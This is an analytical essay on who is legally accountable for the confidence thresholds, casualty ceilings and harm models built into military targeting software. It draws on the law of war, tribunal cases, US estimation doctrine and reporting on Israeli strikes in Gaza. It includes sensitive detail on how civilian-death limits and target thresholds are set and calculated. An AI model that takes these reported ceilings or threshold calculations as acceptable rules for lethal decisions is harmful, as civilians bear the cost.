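# Who is accountable for value tradeoffs built into autonomous targeting systems under the law of war

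## The legal rules on attacks and the kinds of accountability

Armed forces use software to find and rank targets, estimate how many civilians a strike will kill and, in some weapons, carry out the attack. This software works within limits that people set beforehand. An engineer may set the confidence score at which a program lists a building as a military target. A headquarters may set a casualty ceiling, which is the number of expected civilian deaths up to which an officer can approve a strike without asking a superior. Suppose that, months later, an officer approves a strike on a building within both limits, and civilians die. Other people chose those limits without knowing anything about the building or who would be inside. This raises the question of who is accountable for the limits.

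Each limit is an embedded tradeoff, meaning a choice between military gain and civilian risk that someone fixes in a system's settings, data or design before the attack. Most of the rules that apply to these tradeoffs are older than the software. States wrote them for officers who plan or order attacks, and much of the difficulty is in deciding whether a person who sets a number in a program is doing either.

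### The law and whom it binds

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight. It applies equally to all parties, whatever their reasons for going to war. It binds states, organised armed groups that are parties to a conflict, and individual people. It does not bind machines. Although states disagree about most other questions on autonomous weapons, they have provisionally agreed on this point in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

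Most of the detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The treaty binds only the states that have joined it, which the United States and Israel have not. It mainly covers wars between states, so it does not govern most civil wars, even when the government involved has joined it.

Customary law fills much of this gap. A customary rule arises when states generally follow a practice because they regard it as law, and it can bind a state that never signed a treaty on the subject. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes and monitors respect for IHL, set out to survey these rules in the 1990s, partly because a state in a given conflict may not be bound by the relevant treaty (ICRC, 1995). In the resulting study, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005) concluded in *Precautions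 in Attack (Rules 15–21)* that the basic duty to take precautions is customary law in both international and non-international conflicts. The ICRC (2020) therefore draws its list of the rules on attacks from both the Protocol and the study.

So the United States cannot answer a complaint about an airstrike by pointing out that it never ratified the Protocol. But it has more room to dispute the limits of a customary rule, even if it concedes that the rule exists, because customary rules lack the fixed wording of a treaty. Anyone who relies on one must show from military manuals, official statements and conduct what states have accepted.

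### Distinction, and what to do about doubt

Distinction is the duty to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. The ICRC calls it the cornerstone of international humanitarian law (IHL) in its casebook on the law of war. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". That last condition matters for software because a building that met the test when an analyst entered it in a database may fail it on the day of the strike.

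Attackers often cannot be sure whether a person or place is civilian. Under Article 50 of the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for places normally used for civilian purposes, such as homes, schools and places of worship.

It is far less clear how much doubt triggers the presumption. The Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025) compares the differing positions of states. One party to the Protocol declared on ratification that the rule applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the facts reasonably available. Under another state's manual, a person is protected until the state's forces "are sure" that he or she is not a civilian. A third state weighs the remaining doubt against the consequences of not attacking. The United States denied in the previous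 edition of its military manual that any such customary rule existed, but under the current edition commanders start from the assumption that a person is a civilian. Scholars also disagree. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, has argued that when the doubt is about whether a civilian has joined the fighting, the attacker may presume that he has. There is little general agreement beyond the point that an attacker does not need absolute certainty.

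A human officer can apply a vague standard, but a program that labels people or buildings needs a cutoff. The Protocol does not supply one, so whoever picks the cutoff decides how much doubt is too much for every strike that relies on the label. A confidence threshold is therefore a legal position as well as a technical setting, even if the engineer who set it thought of it only as a way to reduce false alarms.

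### Precautions, and the people who must take them

Article 57 of the Protocol lists what people must do before and during an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid incidental harm to civilians or at least minimise it. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

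The duties to verify targets, choose suitable means and methods, and refrain from disproportionate attacks fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The officer who approves the strike plainly decides upon it. It is less clear whether the people who set the system's limits months earlier "plan" it.

The Protocol's duties for those who "plan or decide upon" an attack arguably cover some of the people who set general rules for targeting. The text lists "plan" as an alternative to "decide", so the duties must reach beyond the person who gives the final order. A headquarters that sets which kinds of target its forces may strike, and how many civilian deaths to accept, is planning in the ordinary sense. The phrase "an attack" supports a narrower reading. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, and someone who sets a general threshold may have no particular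 act in view, with no specific target or place and no way to estimate how many civilians would be at risk. The wording fits a campaign headquarters much better than it fits an engineer at a company that sells the same product to several armies. It easily covers a staff officer who approves a target list for next week, but it is harder to say whether it covers an official who approves a default setting for the next five years.

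Two other duties in Article 57 do not specify who must carry them out. The first is to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A drone operator who sees children walk into the frame has this duty even if he did not plan the attack. The second is to take constant care to spare civilians in "the conduct of military operations", which covers more than the attack itself. A lawyer arguing that Article 57 covers software configuration would probably start with this second duty. However, constant care is a broad standard with no specified steps, so it is hard to prove that a particular person fell short of it.

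For states outside the Protocol, the law is even vaguer about who must act. The general customary rule, as Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck formulate it, requires constant care and all feasible precautions without identifying who must take them. Each state therefore largely decides how to divide the work within its own forces. For weapons with autonomous functions, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires persons who authorise, direct or operate them to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. That requirement does not list the people who design the weapons, and the directive deals with design separately, through duties on the military departments and senior officials.

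### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets, or estimates harm, for a human who decides on the attack. The Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, is arguably an autonomous weapon. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, commercial AI models can help American troops identify likely targets in the war in Iran. These models serve as decision support.

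These are working definitions. The term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out, and states were still negotiating a characterisation during the GGE sessions. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the group adopted its report on those sessions on 4 September 2026.

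Under the American directive, whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may find targets, point them out to an operator, prioritize them and time the shot, as long as the operator chooses what to engage. The operator can choose a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. A change in operating procedure could therefore move a weapon from one category to the other without any change to the machine. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but its chief executive has said that in practice the operator makes the final decision to engage. Just Security concludes that a weapon that could be autonomous is reportedly being used as a semi-autonomous one.

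The directive also excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It therefore covers software that ranks targets inside a missile or an armed drone, but does not appear to cover software that does the same ranking at headquarters and is not part of a weapon. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one.

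Value tradeoffs are built into both autonomous and non-autonomous systems, but in different ways. In an autonomous weapon, the settings determine the choice of target at the moment of attack, and no person reviews that choice. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, which raises the question of whether the drones may hunt them one by one across the area. If they do, the size of the search area and the software's criteria for a match determine what they strike, and it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target could bear command responsibility for an unlawful result. Under the draft of the GGE on LAWS, the weapon can still count as autonomous even though a human set those parameters.

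When a system provides decision support, a person reviews every strike, so it is clear whom the law addresses. But that person sees only the candidates that passed the threshold, along with a casualty estimate that depends on someone's assumptions. The ceiling determines whether the estimate calls for a second opinion. The reviewer can reject the recommendation but usually can't change the settings behind it, and may not know what they are.

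The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and expressly provides for weapons that select and engage targets without further operator input. This does not match a defence official's statement to NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop. The official also said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That is right in that software cannot bear a legal duty, but the official's statement does not settle which human in the chain answers for a limit, or what happens if the person who set it worked for a contractor and was never in the chain.

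### What it means to answer for something

Being accountable here means owing an explanation to someone who can pass judgment and impose a consequence. The law and politics of armed conflict provide several forms of accountability. The ICRC's introductory textbook on IHL treats state responsibility separately from individual criminal responsibility. Disciplinary measures, civil claims and political scrutiny are other forms, and each works differently.

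| Form | Who answers | To whom | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | An individual | A national court or court-martial, sometimes an international court | Conviction and punishment, usually prison |
| Disciplinary | A member of the armed forces or an official | Superiors within the service | Reprimand, loss of rank or pay, dismissal |
| State responsibility | A state | The injured state, or an international court that has jurisdiction | A duty to stop the breach and repair the harm |
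| Civil compensation | A state or company, sometimes an individual | Usually a national court, on a claim by victims or their families | Payment of damages |
| Political or institutional | A government, a military command or a supplier | Legislators, inspectors, the press, voters | Disclosure, new rules, loss of office or contracts |

An embedded tradeoff makes each of these kinds of accountability hard to apply for a different reason. A criminal conviction requires a mental element, such as intent or knowledge, which an officer who trusted an official setting may not have had. Disciplinary action can cover mere carelessness, but an officer who stayed within the limits disobeyed no order, and an engineer at a private firm normally has no commanding officer.

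State responsibility does not depend on finding a guilty individual. A state is responsible for an unlawful strike by its armed forces, whether the fault lay with the pilot, the headquarters or the person who set the threshold. Often, however, no court has the power to hear the case. Victims can bring civil claims themselves, but they have to overcome the immunities that protect governments and often their contractors. Governments sometimes pay bereaved families without admitting fault, but these payments come without a judgment on anyone's conduct.

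Political and institutional scrutiny, unlike the other kinds of accountability, can begin before a strike. A court usually examines a particular strike, whereas a legislature can ask a minister to justify the casualty ceiling before anyone has died under it. This scrutiny depends on disclosure, however, and the recent American record on disclosure is mixed. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), but the count excluded everyone killed in airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, found that the military had still not accounted for dozens of that year's victims. The June memorandum from the White House has a section headed "Accountability", under which commanders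 and agency heads remain answerable for how their organisations use AI. The obligations it lists concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the civil liberties and privacy of Americans, but not harm to civilians from airstrikes.

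## What a proportionality judgment is

A casualty ceiling replaces part of a judgment that an officer would otherwise make about each attack. The rule behind that judgment appears twice in Additional Protocol I. Article 51(5)(b) treats a disproportionate attack as a type of indiscriminate attack, which the Protocol forbids. Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to apply the same test. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck concluded that both this rule and the general duty to take precautions are also customary law.

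In both articles, the test is whether the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

### The parts of the rule

The rule covers only incidental harm, which is harm to civilians from an attack on a military objective. An officer who aims at civilians breaks the rule of distinction, and no military gain can justify that. The harm must also come from an "attack" in the legal sense, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* notes that this term has no common understanding. According to the ICRC, an attack that passes the proportionality test is still unlawful if the attacker neglected feasible precautions. For example, if an officer could just as easily bomb a depot at night, when the workers next door are at home, bombing it at noon is unlawful even if the deaths would not be excessive.

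Expected harm is a forecast that depends on an estimate of who is in the area. Just Security describes how the Israeli military made such estimates in Gaza. It divided the territory into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with prewar levels to estimate how many residents remained. Intelligence officers then assumed that the residents of each building had left at the same rate as their neighbours. If half the neighbourhood seemed to have gone, a building that normally housed ten people was counted as housing five. The military typically did not watch the building to check. An officer who weighs five expected deaths against the value of a target is therefore relying on someone else's assumption about how people evacuate.

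The military advantage must be "concrete and direct". The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol explains this as substantial and relatively close, which excludes gains that are hardly perceptible or would appear only in the long term. Destroying a tank counts as such an advantage. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) criticises Israeli experts who weighed civilian damage against "the survival of the state", because the rule applies to attacks, not to a war as a whole. However, how much one attack includes is open to some argument. When the United Kingdom and several other states joined the Protocol, they declared that the advantage means what they anticipate from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. A commander who bombs a bridge to support a larger assault can therefore claim some of the assault's value as part of the military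 advantage.

The Protocol does not define "excessive". Whether expected deaths are excessive depends on the target's military value, so no number is excessive in itself. One expected death can be too many if the target is nearly worthless. Whether a very large number can ever be acceptable is disputed. The ICRC commentary holds that incidental losses should never be extensive, but many military lawyers reply that the treaty's word is "excessive", not "extensive". JURIST criticizes the lack of a definition as easy for attackers to exploit. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court face a higher threshold because its statute requires harm that was "clearly excessive".

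### What the attacker knew

The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that proportionality is judged on the information available before the attack. If an officer has good evidence that a building is empty and forty people die in it, the strike may still have been lawful. A strike that he expects to kill forty people for a trivial gain is unlawful even if the building turns out to be empty. For this reason, the Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don't* (2026) rejects the common practice of judging a whole campaign by its ratio of civilian to combatant deaths.

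A few minutes can change how an attack is judged, as a 1999 NATO air strike in Serbia shows. A NATO aircraft dropped a guided bomb on a railway bridge just as a passenger train was crossing. According to NATO, the man guiding the bomb saw the train less than a second before impact. The aircraft then came round again, and its crew aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge. The train had slid forward, smoke and cloud covered the bridge, and the second bomb hit the train as well. At least ten people died. A committee reviewed the strike in a 2000 report to the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The committee found no basis for investigating the first bomb. Its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in releasing the second, but the committee recommended no investigation of that one either. The target and its military value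 were much the same both times, but by the second attack the crew knew about the train.

Investigators find it hard to ignore a strike's outcome when they judge the decision to launch it. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, gave descriptions of military decisions to laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience. Participants tended to judge a decision differently depending on what they knew about its outcome, especially the harm to civilians. Expertise reduced the bias somewhat, and people who had made operational decisions may have been less prone to it than the lawyers. An officer's written estimate from before the strike is therefore valuable evidence, even if it proved badly wrong.

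The death toll can still be evidence of what the attacker intended. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo, the ICTY trial chamber held that some apparently disproportionate attacks may support the inference that civilians were the real target (*Case No. IT-98-29-T*).

### Why it is a value judgment

Lawfare, a publication on national security law, writes the test as an inequality in which expected civilian harm must not exceed the anticipated military advantage. But the two sides have different units. To compare them, someone has to choose a conversion rate. If $H$ is the expected harm and $A$ is the advantage on some scale, the attack is proportionate when

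$$H \le kA$$

where $k$ is the amount of civilian harm that one unit of advantage can justify. The law does not supply $k$, or a scale for $A$. Better software may improve the estimate of $H$, for instance by modelling how a building collapses, but no amount of data about buildings will reveal how many lives a rocket launcher is worth.

The committee on the NATO bombing recognised this problem. It began with easy cases, saying that an army may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. For harder cases, it listed questions it considered unresolved, including what relative value to give military advantage and civilian harm, what to count, over what period and area to count it, and how much danger a commander must accept for his own forces to spare civilians.

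Before most of the strikes took place, NATO had set a general tradeoff between risk to its own forces and risk to civilians, without any targeting software. For part of the campaign, it set a minimum altitude of 15,000 feet, which protected aircrews but may have prevented them from checking targets with the naked eye. The committee reviewed the altitude as a general policy and accepted it because it believed that modern technology had allowed crews to distinguish military targets in the vast majority of cases. It applied the duty to distinguish, not the proportionality rule, but the review shows that lawyers can examine a general setting as well as the strikes made under it.

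The period over which to count harm matters especially for a setting that an army uses hundreds of times. In *Kupreškić*, an earlier ICTY case, the trial judges suggested that repeated attacks in the grey area of the law might be unlawful in their cumulative effect, even if no single attack clearly was. The committee disagreed that lawful attacks could become a crime simply by accumulating. It read the passage as calling for an overall assessment of civilian victims against the goals of the campaign. It is therefore unclear how a court would treat a lenient threshold that produced many borderline strikes but no flagrant one.

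### The reasonable commander

Because military advantage and civilian injury have no common unit, the law relies on an imagined person of sound judgment. The committee thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give the two the same relative weight, and that commanders from different countries, with different training and combat experience, would not always agree in close cases. It proposed that the "reasonable military commander" should do the weighing, and expected such commanders to agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

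The committee's choice of a commander over a lawyer affects the result because it gives the decision to the profession whose work the rule restrains. Three years later, the judges in *Galić* used a more neutral description. They asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Under this test, judges consider the situation from the attacker's position but do not excuse him for ignoring a report he had. If an officer relied on software, judges could ask whether he made reasonable use of the available information when he accepted its casualty estimate without asking where it came from.

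One incident in the case shows how judges apply the standard. In June 1993, residents of Dobrinja, a suburb of Sarajevo, held a football tournament in a car park, with about 200 spectators. During the second match, two mortar shells landed on the pitch and, the judges found, killed more than ten people and injured about a hundred. A Bosnian army brigade's report listed 11 dead, including six combatants, and 87 wounded, including 55 combatants. A majority of the judges held that the attack would have been unlawful even if the gunners had known about the soldiers and aimed at them, because anyone would expect shelling such a crowd, with many children in it, to cause excessive civilian harm.

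The majority did not offer a ratio or a maximum number. Most of the casualties were soldiers by the brigade's count, so a rule that civilian casualties must not outnumber military ones would have allowed the attack.

### How far experts agree

The reasonable commander standard is useful only if reasonable commanders reach broadly similar answers. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested whether they do. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academic experts in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American citizens. Each group read two wartime scenarios and judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate.

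The researchers examined whether experts converged on similar answers, responded to the relevant facts, and resisted bias. Unlike the laypeople, the academics and officers responded well to the relevant facts and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group converged to a reasonable degree. In terms of the inequality above, they knew what belonged on each side but did not agree on $k$. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said the team had hoped that experts would help it find the coefficient that turns military value into a permitted number of deaths, but the experts could not. The institute also reported large differences between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers. The Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than the American officers did, although the study predates the war in Gaza that began in 2023.

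When Janina Dill, a scholar of the ethics and law of war, circulated an earlier survey of this kind, three American specialists in military law objected that her scenarios lacked context and asked people to judge the results of attacks instead of what the attacker anticipated. Dill (2015) replied in the Just Security article *"Proportionate" collateral damage and why we should care about what civilians think* that one aim of her project was to find out whether commanders' views converge at all.

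The complaint about context also partly applies to the 2020 experiment. A real commander has a staff, a legal adviser and weeks of intelligence, and might give a different number than on a questionnaire. But this does not show that commanders agree in practice. The participants disagreed even though they had identical facts, and officers in different headquarters often disagree about the facts too.

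Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment since. The nearest recent work concerns the general public. PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026) describes a series of studies in which people's moral values were a more consistent predictor of how many civilian deaths they would accept than their political party's norms were. The difference between left and right persisted in a study the researchers ran as the Israel-Hamas war broke out.

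Others have proposed ways to deal with the disagreement. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, argues that experts who disagree this widely can hardly offer practical guidance, and suggests using virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person deciding. Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, would focus on the steps an army takes before an attack and the investigation it carries out afterwards. Cohen's proposal is easier to enforce, because an investigator who cannot prove that twelve deaths were too many can still prove that nobody checked the building, or that the official who set a threshold kept no record of the reasons.

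### The 200-metre standard

The ICTY once tried to use a fixed number to settle the difficult question of what an army's artillery had been aimed at. Ante Gotovina was a Croatian general in Operation Storm, the August 1995 offensive that retook the Krajina region from Serb forces. His artillery shelled Knin and three other towns. The prosecution argued that he had attacked the towns themselves, while the defence argued that his gunners had aimed at military targets inside them.

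In April 2011 the trial judges treated a shell that landed within 200 metres of an identified military target as aimed at that target. They thought too many shells had landed farther away to be explained by error, and they relied heavily on this in concluding that the shelling was an unlawful attack on civilians. They sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison.

In November 2012 all five appeal judges agreed that the trial judges had failed to justify the 200-metre margin. No evidence pointed to that figure, and the trial judges had not explained how they arrived at it. They had also applied it uniformly, although the guns stood at different distances from the towns and accuracy varies with range and weather. The appeal judges then acquitted Gotovina by three votes to two. The two dissenters thought that the remaining evidence, including his order to put the towns under artillery fire, could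 still support a conviction.

*Gotovina* was mainly about whether the shelling was aimed at military targets, so it is not a direct precedent on proportionality. Proportionality came up because the Croatian army had shelled places in Knin where it believed the Krajina Serb leader, Milan Martić, might be. The trial judges found this fire disproportionate, but the appeal majority objected that they had not concretely assessed the military advantage.

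The appeal judges rejected the number because nobody could trace it to evidence. They did not reject fixed figures in general, and might well have accepted a margin of error drawn from test firings of the same guns at the same range. An engineer's confidence threshold could be rejected for the same reason.

### A fixed rule or a fresh judgment

Lawyers can draw opposite conclusions from this evidence. If experts with the same facts give very different answers, civilians' safety depends partly on which officer is on duty. A fixed rule would treat similar cases alike and have an identifiable author, and outsiders could examine it before anyone died. A Lawfare article describes renewed interest in standardised methods of assessing proportionality, including some that use AI. It also describes suspicion of these methods, especially among humanitarians who are reluctant to declare any level of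 civilian killing acceptable in advance.

The stronger legal objection is that a fixed limit on civilian deaths leaves out the military advantage those deaths must be weighed against. A limit of ten treats ten deaths as equally acceptable whether the target is a truck or an army headquarters. An army could set different limits for different classes of target, but a headquarters' value also changes from day to day and may be close to nothing once the staff have left. Using one value of $k$ across the army also doesn't prevent error. If nobody knows the right value, every officer repeats the same mistake instead of making different ones.

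Fixed numbers are therefore much easier to justify when they restrict attacks than when they authorise them. A headquarters can use a number to make an officer stop and consult a superior, which will make decisions more consistent without removing anyone's duty to weigh the particular attack. It cannot lawfully use the number to excuse the officer from that duty, because the people who chose the number did not know what the attack would gain.

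## How the judgment is written into software

A casualty ceiling is the easiest built-in tradeoff to recognise because it is stated as a number of deaths. But before an officer compares a strike with the ceiling, other people have already decided what the software counts as a target, how much doubt is acceptable, and how the software estimates who is nearby. These people often work for different organisations and may not know what the others chose.

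| Setting | What it decides | Who usually sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Target categories and training data | What the software looks for | Headquarters and its lawyers define the categories; analysts and engineers choose and label the examples |
| Confidence threshold | How much doubt about a target's identity is acceptable | Engineers, sometimes with the military user |
| Harm model | How many civilians the attacker expects to kill | Technical agencies and intelligence staff |
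| Casualty ceiling | How many expected deaths an officer may accept without asking a superior | Political leaders or a senior headquarters |
| Limits on area, time and number of strikes | Where and how long a weapon may search, and how much harm may add up | Headquarters, and the commander who launches the weapon |

### Categories and training data

Target-recognition software learns from examples that people have labelled. A program that looks for radars learns from images of radars, and one that looks for militants learns from records of people whom an intelligence service already considers militants. Labelling a radar is mostly technical, but labelling a person involves a legal judgment about whether he is a fighter or a protected civilian.

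After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, Israel used a broad definition of a military target in Gaza. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley 2024, The New York Times) reported that the definition included money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds. Many lawyers would say that a money changer for an armed group is still a civilian. A confidence threshold cannot correct a category that is too broad. Even if a program correctly gives a 99 percent probability that someone is a money changer, a strike on him may still be unlawful.

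Some software also lets commanders rank the categories. In the Maven Smart System, which American forces used in the Iran campaign, commanders can list types of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, in order of strategic importance, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Such a ranking contains a judgment about military advantage, which thresholds and ceilings usually leave out. But a ranking of radar stations in general cannot show how much a particular radar matters at the time of an attack.

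### The arithmetic of a confidence threshold

Suppose a correct strike is worth $V$ and a mistaken one costs $C$, and that holding fire is worth zero. If the probability that the target is what the software reports is $p$, the expected value of striking is

$$pV - (1-p)C$$

This is positive when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+V}$$

An engineer who sets the threshold at 0.9 therefore sets $C/(C+V)$ at 0.9, which makes $C$ nine times $V$. Of 100 strikes on objects that each have exactly a 90 percent chance of being a radar, about 90 would hit radars and 10 would hit something else. Together, the strikes would break even if the harm from each mistake were nine times the benefit of each success.

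The implied ratio rises steeply as the threshold approaches 1. At a threshold of 0.8, one mistaken strike counts as much as four correct ones. At 0.95 it counts as much as nineteen, and at 0.99 as much as ninety-nine. Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the weight on errors by eleven, though it may look like a small adjustment on a settings page. Whatever the engineer's reason for picking 0.9, the weapon will attack as if someone had decided that one mistaken strike is as bad as nine correct ones are good.

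This reading holds only if the software's scores are accurate probabilities, and they may not be in a new place. If engineers tested a program in open desert and the army uses it in a city full of satellite dishes and water tanks, perhaps only 75 percent of the objects that score 0.9 will be radars. Without anyone changing the setting, the army would then be accepting strikes that make sense only if an error does no more than three times as much harm as a success does good.

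A single threshold also assumes the same ratio between the harm of a mistaken strike and the value of a correct one for every target. Striking a rusting truck mistaken for a radar may only waste a munition, while striking a hospital because its antenna was mistaken for a radar may kill dozens of people. The value of a correct strike varies just as much.

The same arithmetic applies to a list of people. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an article in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, reported that a program of that name had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Its sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said the army knew that the program made errors in about 10 percent of cases, which would be some 3,700 people if the rate held across the whole list. An army would see a net benefit in attacking everyone on such a list only if it counted a mistaken killing as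 less than nine times as bad as a correct one was good. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male, which would have caught only some of the errors.

The law does not adopt this calculation, and no treaty lets an attacker trade one civilian for nine militants. The calculation is useful because it shows the assumptions built into a setting. The confidence threshold deals with doubt about whether the target is what it seems, so it falls under the rule of distinction. A casualty ceiling deals with the bystanders an attacker expects to kill while hitting a genuine target, so it falls under proportionality. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would mean fewer strikes on water tanks, but it would not protect a family living next to a real radar.

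### How the United States estimates civilian harm

To apply a ceiling, an army needs a forecast of civilian deaths. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that the Pentagon has since replaced, describes the American method, which has five levels. At each of the first four, an analyst takes a hazard radius for the weapon from a published table and checks whether any civilian building or gathering place lies within it. If none does, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. If one does, the analyst usually moves up a level and considers tighter restrictions, such as using a guided bomb with a delayed fuze that explodes inside the target or underground.

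The fifth level is the first at which the analyst estimates how many civilians the strike will kill or injure, using tables of population density and casualty factors for each type of weapon. The analyst then compares the estimate with the "noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value" (NCV). If the estimate is higher, the strike needs approval under a special process for sensitive targets.

The hazard radius also contains a tradeoff. For the first three levels, the instruction sets the radius at the distance where a person standing in the open in a summer-weight uniform has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. At the fourth level, it uses damage to nearby buildings instead and assumes that civilians are inside them. A commander who is told that the estimate is "low" has therefore accepted a risk that someone else chose, and may not know how large it is.

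The method also leaves out several ways in which civilians die. It does not count people who walk or drive past, it assumes that weapons work as designed, and it excludes secondary explosions, such as a hidden store of ammunition going off. In March 2017 an American aircraft bombed two snipers in a building in Mosul, Iraq. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died, according to Defense Daily. The officer who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the approving officer would have refused the strike if he had known.

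Misidentifying the target is an even larger problem. According to a footnote in the instruction, operational experience indicated that most incidents of collateral damage came from this mistake. A good forecast of harm to bystanders is little help if the people in the target building are also civilians.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned commanders against treating the estimate's figures as "ground truth" and called them perishable. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), likewise describes its method as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework". The American procedure ends with two questions: whether the harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and whether the decision must go to a higher level. The cutoff value is used to answer only the second question.

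A joint technical group produces the hazard radii, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory helps with the population tables. The president or the secretary of defense sets the cutoff value, and if they give no guidance, the regional commander may set it. The instruction adds that nobody should read the method as state practice for the purposes of customary law. The United States thus tried to prevent critics from citing its limits as evidence of what the law requires.

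### The history of the cutoff value

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily how the American ceilings began. On the first day of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, the Predator drone cell he was running found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were bodyguards. Some months later, U.S. Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. Gersten said the purpose was to have an objective figure that "the lawyers could be told to stand down on".

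The ceiling was 30 civilian deaths during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. For much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets. During the campaign against Islamic State, Gersten sometimes needed approval for 15 and telephoned the head of Central Command in the middle of the night. He recalled that the general told him every time to do what he thought best, so by his account the ceiling never stopped a strike he asked for. This is one officer's memory, and having to call may have discouraged weaker requests.

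The Pentagon stopped using cutoff values in 2018. A spokesman said it "did not find them to be either effective or useful". Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, disagreed, citing strong evidence that lower values led to less civilian harm. Marc Garlasco, a former targeting officer, thought the values had served little purpose because the military did not check its predictions against the actual deaths. These views are compatible, because a low cutoff can make commanders more careful even if the forecasts are poor. When the cutoff is high and the forecasts are poor, it mostly gives commanders permission to strike.

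*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses the discarded NCV as a threshold of acceptable civilian harm for testing the targeting decisions of large language models.

### The ceilings reported in Gaza

Abraham reported that in the first weeks of the war the Israeli army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a single junior militant. For the most senior Hamas officials, the accepted number exceeded 100.

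The New York Times investigation, published in December 2024, drew on a much wider group of more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Kingsley described four levels of risk, which allowed zero, five, ten or twenty expected civilian deaths. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had often approved strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and the limit rarely reached ten. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the military leadership made twenty the standard and authorized mid-ranking officers to use it, including in strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters.

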